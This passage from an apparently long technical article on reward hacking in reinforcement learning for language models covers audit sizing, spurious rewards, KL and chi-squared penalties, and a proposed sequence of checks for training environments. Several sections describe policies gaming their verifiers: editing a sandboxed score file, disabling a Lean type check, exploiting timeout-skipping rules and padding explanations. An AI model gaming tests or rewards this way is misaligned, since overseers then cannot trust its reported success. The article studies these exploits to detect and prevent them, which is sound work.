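If an audit of n randomly chosen rewarded rollouts finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/n. After a clean audit of 1,000 rollouts from a million that earned a reward, up to about 3,000 of the million could still be wrong at that confidence level.

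Suppose 0.07% of all rollouts show a behaviour that is wrong but earns a reward. A random sample of 1,000 rollouts misses it with probability 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 50%. With 512 rollouts per step, the policy would produce this behaviour about once every three steps, which is often enough for training to reinforce it. Sampling only rewarded rollouts makes the audit more efficient. If 30% of rollouts earn a reward, the behaviour makes up 0.23% of those, and a sample of 1,000 misses it only about 10% of the time.

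The timing of an audit matters as much as its size. In the earlier example of a spreading trigger, the log-odds rose by 0.07 per step. At that rate, a behaviour would go from 0.07% to 10% of rollouts in about 72 steps, so a clean audit at step 1,000 would be weak evidence about step 1,100. Spreading the same number of audited rollouts over many steps makes such growth easier to notice, but the 3/n bound applies only to the behaviour's average rate over the period.

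The formula also requires that the auditor never miss an error. If the auditor catches a random 60% of errors, a clean sample of 1,000 gives an upper bound of 0.5% instead of 0.3%. If it always misses a certain kind of error, no sample will reveal it, however large. This can happen when the auditor is a model with the same weaknesses as the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning models as judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge meant to be the reference standard.

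Targeted audits sample the rollouts where errors are most likely. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.07% of all rollouts, and half of those cases fall within the 1% selected by a filter, such as one for passing rollouts with unusually short answers. The behaviour then occurs in 3.5% of the selected rollouts, so 100 audits of that group would miss it less than 3% of the time, compared with about 50% for 1,000 audits drawn at random from all rollouts.

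Rare successes on hard prompts are another good target for audits, since GRPO reinforces them most strongly and they are the most likely to be wrong. Audits can also target prompts whose success rate has suddenly jumped, phrases that are quickly becoming more common, and rollouts on which two verifiers disagree. In one study of self-generated rewards that Gupta and Joshi cite, obtaining true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately but not when they chose them at random.

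A targeted audit gives no upper bound on the error rate for behaviour that its filter leaves out. Developers therefore need random audits to estimate the overall error rate and targeted audits to find rare errors. They should report the results separately, because combining them would distort the estimated error rate.

### Why better benchmark scores do not vindicate a reward

A rising score on an independent benchmark can't replace audits of the reward, because scores can rise even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *Spurious Rewards* (2026) in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

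The gains did not carry over to Llama and OLMo 2 models, which improved little or got worse, and they largely disappeared on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards* argues that clipping produced the gains by strengthening the model's existing habit of reasoning in a code-like style. Clipping can favour existing habits because it restricts rare tokens more than common ones. If an update can raise a token's probability by at most 20%, a token at 1% can only reach 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%.

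Another explanation is contamination. Training may have helped the model recall MATH-500 answers that it had memorised, which would fit its unstable results with random rewards on newly generated problems. A third group calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and found gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family as well. They attribute the result to the strength of the starting model. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, but in all three explanations the improvement comes from the model and not from the reward.

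He et al. report a similar result with rewards that were almost always wrong. They chose 32 problems on which the policy's majority answer was nearly always incorrect, then rewarded the policy for matching that answer. After step 100, none of the majority answers was right, yet scores on two other sets of competition problems improved. Training apparently made the policy more consistent, which helped on problems where its majority answer was already correct.

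A stable average can also hide losses. In a study of majority-vote training cited by Gupta and Joshi, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Yet their average single-attempt success rate stayed level or rose, presumably because they became more reliable on the problems they could still solve.

Developers can make benchmark results more informative by training a second copy of the policy with random rewards. If that copy improves by 21 points and the policy trained with the real reward improves by 29, only the 8-point difference is evidence that the reward is useful. Gupta and Joshi also recommend using models from more than one family and benchmarks published after the models' training data was collected. Even then, a good score shows only that the policy improved on average. A model could do well on a new mathematics benchmark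 and still have learned to cheat on coding tasks.

### Changing the reward along with the policy

If audits keep finding new errors, developers may need to revise the reward during training. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no fixed evaluation can cover everything the designers want. They use a model from economics in which an agent divides limited effort among several qualities, only some of which affect its reward.

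Suppose the designers value accuracy and clarity equally, but the reward measures only accuracy. If the policy's behaviour depends half on the reward and half on the designers' true goal, accuracy has a weight of 1 and clarity 0.5. If each quality also grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the policy devotes 80% of its effort to accuracy and 20% to clarity, although an equal split would be best. Adding clarity to the reward fixes this imbalance, but any other quality the reward leaves out still gets too little effort.

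According to Wang and Huang, the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use, because each useful combination of tools adds a new quality to check. If every pair of tools matters, five tools create at least 15 qualities and 20 tools create at least 210. Two checks per tool would then cover at most 67% of the qualities with five tools and at most 19% with 20.

These results depend heavily on their assumptions. The model assumes that the policy gives less weight to unmeasured qualities, so the proof mostly works out the consequences. The model also does not apply when only one quality matters, such as whether a proof of a given theorem is valid. For agents, a single test of the final result can check many combinations of tools at once, so checks may not have to grow as fast as combinations. But in tasks such as writing, where nobody can list every quality that matters, the argument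 does give reason to expect that fixing one gap will shift the problem to another.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward that changes during training. Every five steps, a language-model agent checks recent rollouts and their scores for weaknesses in the reward and proposes several revisions. A revision can change the criteria, how a judge scores them, or how the scores are combined. The system then scores the same rollouts with the current reward and each proposed revision, and adopts a revision only if it corrects the suspected errors without disrupting useful scores.

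They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on writing and roleplay. Three other language models judged the results.

| Reward | Writing score | Roleplay score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed general rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Final EvoRS reward, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Only the criteria change | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The third row is the best evidence for changing the reward over time. The final reward contained everything the system had learned, but it worked much less well in roleplay when it was used unchanged from the start of training. EvoRS also reduced the rate of known hacking patterns in writing from 7.7% before training to 6.5%, while the fixed rubric raised it to 13.8%. Li and colleagues defined these patterns in advance and hid them from the agent that revised the reward, so the agent couldn't simply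 optimise for the audit.

However, the differences in writing quality were small, and language models provided the reward, its revisions and the final scores. If they all give high scores to the same superficial style, the reward and the policy could both shift towards it, and every score would rise whether or not the writing improved. The agent adds outside knowledge about good writing, so the propositions from Moya and colleagues don't rule out real improvement, but the agent can't correct errors it fails to detect.

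Majority-vote training is the extreme case of a reward that changes with the policy, and it ends in collapse. Another self-generated reward is based on the policy's confidence in its own answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy exploited a frozen version of this reward near step 100, while a version that updated with the policy remained stable for 150 steps. In longer runs by other researchers, the updating version collapsed too. Updating the reward may therefore delay hacking without preventing it.

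To reduce this risk, developers can test every revision on a stored collection of known errors and legitimate solutions, as they do with repairs before training. They also need audits from a source that neither the policy nor the system revising the reward can influence. Each revision changes what the training score means, so only these audits allow a fair comparison between early and late versions of the policy. If the training score rises after a revision but the audited success rate falls, developers should restore the earlier reward and a copy of the policy saved before the change.

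## How much exploration the evidence permits

An imperfect reward can still be useful, because developers control how hard the policy searches against it. Wang and colleagues list this search pressure as one of three causes of reward hacking. A flawed reward may be safe enough for choosing between a few responses but unsafe for thousands of training steps.

### Ways to limit the search

The lightest search is best-of-n sampling. The model writes *n* responses to a prompt, the reward picks the best one, and the model's parameters stay the same. Compared with the original model, the chosen responses have a KL divergence of at most

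log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this upper bound is about 1.8 nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves the bound.

Best-of-n sampling also limits how much more common any single behaviour can become. An exploit can only be chosen if at least one of the *n* responses contains it, so its probability can grow at most *n*-fold. With n = 16, an exploit that appears in 0.1% of responses can reach at most 1.6%. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and with the same KL divergence of 1.8 nats, a policy could raise that exploit from 0.1% to 36% of its responses.

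Shorter runs give the policy fewer chances to find rare exploits, but the number of steps means little without the learning rate, because larger updates reinforce an exploit sooner. Restricting tools can rule out some exploits entirely. For example, a policy without network access can't download an answer no matter how long it trains.

RLHF usually uses a KL penalty to limit how far a model moves from its starting point, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that recent training with verifiable rewards has generally dropped the penalty to let models move further. The paper's method instead discourages parameter settings where a small change would alter the reward a lot. On competition mathematics, a small Qwen model scored 57.6% with this method and 54.8% with ordinary GRPO. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR*,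 the correction depends entirely on the verifier's reward, so it adds no information about which accepted answers are right.

### What a KL penalty does to accepted errors

With a pass-or-fail reward, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β has a simple form:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

All accepted answers to a prompt earn the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. If 90% of the original model's accepted answers to that prompt are right, 90% will still be right after ideal training, whatever the value of β. In theory, training makes accepted errors more common without increasing their share of accepted answers.

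Real training departs from this ideal because the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured the effect on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Their verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because the verifier penalised that answer on the other 63. When one wrong answer worked on all 64, the share averaged 16% after training but varied widely between runs. At the next higher learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points, with increases in all ten runs.

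The model was tiny, but the experiment helps explain why weak tests for individual programs did little harm while shared trigger words caused collapse. It also suggests that the most important errors to repair are those the model already makes on many prompts. In the same setting, Li and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points between two repairs that removed equally many verifier errors.

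### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of search pressure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimised a policy against a small model and recorded the gold score.

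The gold score first rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gain:

Best of n: R = d(α − βd)
Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β the later loss. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

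In these experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the authors warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be applied to the other. The curves also don't cover a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

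More preference data supports a longer search, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL budget. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further search brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 12%. The predicted dependence on *M* fitted their experiments well, but they selected among or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

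### When a small divergence hides a large failure

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. The paper proves that if rewards under the original policy are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an average reward as high as you like while its KL divergence from the original policy is as close to zero as you like. If the huge rewards come from errors, that policy may do the real task no better than the original.

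A policy rewarded for program speed can greatly increase its average reward through an exploit while staying close to the original policy. One KernelBench exploit was scored as a speed-up of 93,862 times. Suppose the original policy produces it once in a million attempts and the trained policy once in a thousand. The exploit alone then adds about 94 to the average reward, while a legitimate program might earn 2. The KL divergence between the two policies is only about 0.006 nats, because the other 99.9% of the policy's behaviour has hardly changed.

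Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents this particular failure, and a pass-or-fail reward already has a fixed range. GRPO also reduces the effect of extreme rewards by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but the exploit would still get the largest possible advantage in its group.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for text that one of the models would score too highly. The highest-scoring text they found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would require about 13 nats of KL divergence. Light tails guarantee a good outcome only if the reward model's errors are also independent of real quality, and the falling gold scores in the earlier experiments suggest that the errors often depend on quality.

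*Correlated Proxies* proposes a different penalty. *Correlated Proxies* assumes that the training reward has a correlation *r* with the true reward across the behaviour of an original, or base, policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation makes the policy worse than this base policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the paper proves that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (training-reward improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

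The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how much the policy has changed, and it penalises behaviour that was rare and has become common much more heavily than KL does. In the speed example, χ² is about 1. If the exploit had started at a probability of one in a billion, KL would only have doubled to about 0.013, but χ² would have been about 1,000.

The paper applies the penalty to the situations the policy reaches as well as to its actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, slightly smaller insulin doses looked like a minor change in actions but led to dangerous glucose levels. The table gives the true reward in three of the paper's environments, with each penalty at its best setting.

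| Training | Traffic control (thousands) | Glucose control (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | Not tested |

Penalising situations is equivalent to penalising actions for a chatbot that gives a single response, but not for agents that take many steps. The χ² penalty conflicts with open-ended exploration because it becomes infinite for any behaviour that the base policy never produces. It therefore suits developers who want to improve known behaviour using a reward they only partly trust.

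### An order of checks

Developers can match the amount of exploration to the evidence by requiring a reward to pass increasingly resource-intensive checks. The following sequence is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole.

| Check | Evidence needed | Result that stops the process | Exploration a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent and useless solutions | A second, independently written specification; useless answers, such as empty output | The specifications conflict, or a useless answer passes | None |
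| 2. Reference solutions | At least three correct solutions per task, using different methods | The verifier rejects one | Scoring finished models, with people reading samples |
| 3. Known wrong solutions | At least 20 wrong solutions per task, mostly written by models | The verifier accepts one | Best of 16, without tools |
| 4. Isolated grader | Attempts from inside the sandbox to read answers, change tests or write scores | Any attempt succeeds | Best of 16, with tools in a fresh sandbox |
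| 5. Named attacker | Ten attempts per task by a model at least as capable as the policy, with access to the tests | One confirmed exploit | A pilot run of 500 steps |
| 6. Pilot run | At least 512 tasks; independent checks of 400 rewarded rollouts at the start, middle and end | Correctness falls while reward rises, or the hacked share could exceed 5% | A longer run, 250 steps at a time |
| 7. Larger run | Random and targeted audits every 250 steps | The same results as in the pilot, or any exploit that works across tasks | The next 250 steps |

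A failure in any of the first five checks stops exploration only on the affected tasks, unless the flaw is in something other tasks share. Developers can repair or drop the affected tasks. After any repair, they need to repeat the earlier checks, because a test that blocks an exploit may also reject correct work.

Two of the numbers come from experiments. The minimum of 512 tasks is based on the majority-vote runs, which stayed stable on 128 problems but failed on 512 or more. The pilot length reflects how long policies have taken to find exploits. Gupta and Joshi, for example, report 68 to 478 steps for biases planted in a judge. Neither number is guaranteed to hold for other rewards. R1-Zero developed new behaviors after step 8,000, so a pilot without exploits can't show that a run of that length is safe.

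The other numbers are proposals that balance the effort each check takes against what it can detect. A verifier that rejects all 20 randomly chosen wrong solutions could still accept up to 14% of such solutions, at 95% confidence. Ten attacks have an 11% chance of missing an exploit that works one time in five. The 5% limit on the hacked share is the most arbitrary, and a share that rises from 1% to 4% may be more worrying than one that stays at 6%.

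### A worked example with 1,000 code tasks

Suppose a developer has 1,000 programming tasks with unit tests. All the counts below are invented.

| Check | Tasks entering | Tasks that fail | Repaired | Dropped | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent and useless solutions | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 980 |
| 2. Reference solutions | 980 | 110 | 80 | 30 | 950 |
| 3. Known wrong solutions | 950 | 240 | 170 | 70 | 880 |
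| 4. Isolated grader | 880 | 880 | 870 | 10 | 870 |
| 5. Named attacker | 870 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 790 |

All the tasks fail the fourth check because they share a test runner whose score file the policy can edit. Moving the score outside the sandbox fixes 870 of them, and the developer drops ten tasks that need network access. The attacker then breaks 23% of the remaining tasks, the same rate Rajan found on SWE-bench Pro V2.

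The 790 remaining tasks go into the pilot. At each audit, engineers check 400 randomly chosen rewarded programs by running new tests and reading the code.

| Step | Average reward | Wrong programs among 400 rewarded | Share of all rollouts rewarded and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 8 (2%) | 0.29 |
| 250 | 0.44 | 12 (3%) | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 140 (35%) | 0.39 |

The pilot passes at step 250, where the 95% upper bound on the hacked share is just under 5%. By step 500, the reward has risen by another 16 points while correctness has fallen by 4. Step 500 would look like the best checkpoint so far if judged by the reward alone.

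The engineers find that most of the 140 programs are written to run forever on difficult inputs. When several tests time out together, the test runner treats the machine as overloaded and skips them. The attacker never triggered this rule because each of its programs timed out on at most one test. The exploit works on almost every task, so dropping individual tasks wouldn't help.

The developer discards the trained policy, makes the runner count every timeout as a failure, and repeats the earlier checks. The stricter runner rejects slow but correct reference solutions on 25 tasks. Longer time limits fix 15 of these, and the developer drops the other 10.

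A second pilot starts from the original policy and ends with an average reward of 0.50. The final audit finds 10 wrong programs among 400, so about 49% of all rollouts are rewarded and correct. The policy is better than the first pilot's, although its average reward is lower. With 220 tasks removed, the developer can begin a longer run on the remaining 780, of which 390 needed no repair of their own and 390 needed at least one.

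### Proof rewards and rubric rewards

With a proof reward, most of the work shifts to the first check, where developers must confirm that each formal statement means what they intended and does not rest on contradictory assumptions. They can test the checker once for all tasks, but a single flaw in it would stop all of them. In one Terminal-Bench 4.1 task, Rajan's attacker used a custom tactic to disable the kernel's type check and get a Lean proof accepted. Replaying an exported copy of the proof through a separate kernel should prevent this.

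Proofs are also easier to audit because separate kernels can recheck every accepted one, so developers don't have to rely on a sample of 400. If the statements are well tested and the checkers are isolated, developers can therefore justify much longer runs with a proof reward than with the code tasks, and reviewers can focus on the statements.

Rubric rewards are the hardest to approve for exploration because there may be no reference solution and no easy way to judge answers independently. For the third check, developers can measure how often the reward prefers the worse of two answers. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) call this rate the selection error in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain decisions made by access-control rules, a task where a program can determine exactly which facts mattered.

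One of the flawed rewards checked whether the cited facts were enough to explain the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. It scored the worse explanation higher 21% of the time. During training, the model learned to pad its explanations, such as by citing eight facts when three were enough. The flawed reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871.

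A reward that checked only the decision had a selection error of 50%, yet it caused less damage. Nearly every response got full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore also recorded whether a reward was too generous on average, and used a short pilot to see how often all rollouts scored the same. Together these measures predicted the kind of failure, but the amount of damage varied between replications, so they do not give a universal cut-off.

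Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. Even an accurate judge can't make up for a rubric that omits important faults, so the pilot for a rubric reward should include experts who compare answers without seeing the rubric. Until the pilot passes, best-of-16 selection is a reasonable limit. After that, a few hundred training steps, as in the last stage of DeepSeek-R1, are easier to defend than a few thousand.

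### How published schemes differ

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies of verifier errors. They ask researchers to identify the verifier and its settings, and to measure both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also ask them to report an oracle reward beside the training reward, probe model judges with attacks, and show how results vary between runs. The protocol includes controls that the sequence of checks lacks, such as training with random rewards and testing more than one model family. However, it doesn't cover whether the policy can reach the grader or specify which results should stop training.

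Rajan's environment quality score does lead to a decision:

score = 0.35V + 0.30(1 − H) + 0.20F₁ + 0.15D

*V* measures how well the tests separate good patches from bad ones, and *H* is the share of exploits that pass. *F₁* measures how well a model judge agrees with the test results, and *D* reflects how learnable the task is for different models. Tasks that score above 0.70 are kept (38 of 50), those from 0.40 to 0.70 go to repair (11), and those below 0.40 are dropped (1).

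A weighted average is useful for deciding which tasks to repair first, which is all Rajan uses it for. Using it to decide which tasks to train on would be risky, because high scores on some measures can hide a serious flaw in another. A task that accepted 90% of exploits would still score 0.73 and stay in the set if its other three measures were perfect. The score can also improve without a real repair. In one run, the average for 11 tasks rose from 0.57 to 0.82, but running the tests confirmed a repair for only one of the eight hackable tasks. The sequence of checks avoids this by requiring each task to pass every stage.

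### Is checking too expensive?

The automated checks are cheap compared with training a large model. Rajan's three rounds of attacks on 49 tasks, including the comparisons with reference patches, cost $14.36 in model fees. Human work costs much more. The engineers who revised SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 hours, or about 50 minutes per task. At that rate, the 610 failures in the first, second, third and fifth checks of the worked example would take about 510 hours.

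That may be too much for a small team, but the team can stop at an earlier check and use best-of-n sampling. Choosing rollouts carefully also reduces the number of audits needed. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studied how to allocate a fixed budget for a stronger verifier during GRPO. On programming problems, prioritizing groups with few passing rollouts suppressed hacking with half as many checks. This makes sense because GRPO gives the largest advantages to rare passes.

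The paper also changes the reward for a hack that an audit catches. Suppose a pass normally earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If every pass in a group is a hack, giving those hacks 0 makes all the rewards equal, so the group has no effect on the policy. Giving them −1 reverses the original advantages and discourages the hacks. The experiments started with policies that already hacked in about a quarter of rollouts, so they provide little evidence about how much effort it takes to find a rare exploit.

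Dropping tasks can narrow the policy's experience in a way that is easy to miss, because the tasks that are hardest to verify may also be the most open-ended. Developers should compare the dropped tasks with the kept ones and build better verifiers for any kind of work that has mostly disappeared from the set.

### Could developers optimise for the checks?

Once passing the checks becomes the goal, environment builders may learn to pass them without improving the reward. They could tune their tests against the known attacker, or make the tests so strict that legitimate solutions fail too, as happened by accident with the KernelBench verifier.

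Separate teams can reduce the problem. The people who approve an environment should hide some exploits, correct solutions and attacking models from the people who build it. They should also give the most weight to the audited pilot, because it measures what the policy learned and is harder to pass with superficial repairs.

Even a good audit becomes less reliable when builders can retry it. If a bad environment has a 10% chance of passing an audit, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten independent audits. Builders should report every failed attempt and explain what they changed before trying again. Each retry needs new audit samples and, where possible, an attacker they have not used before.
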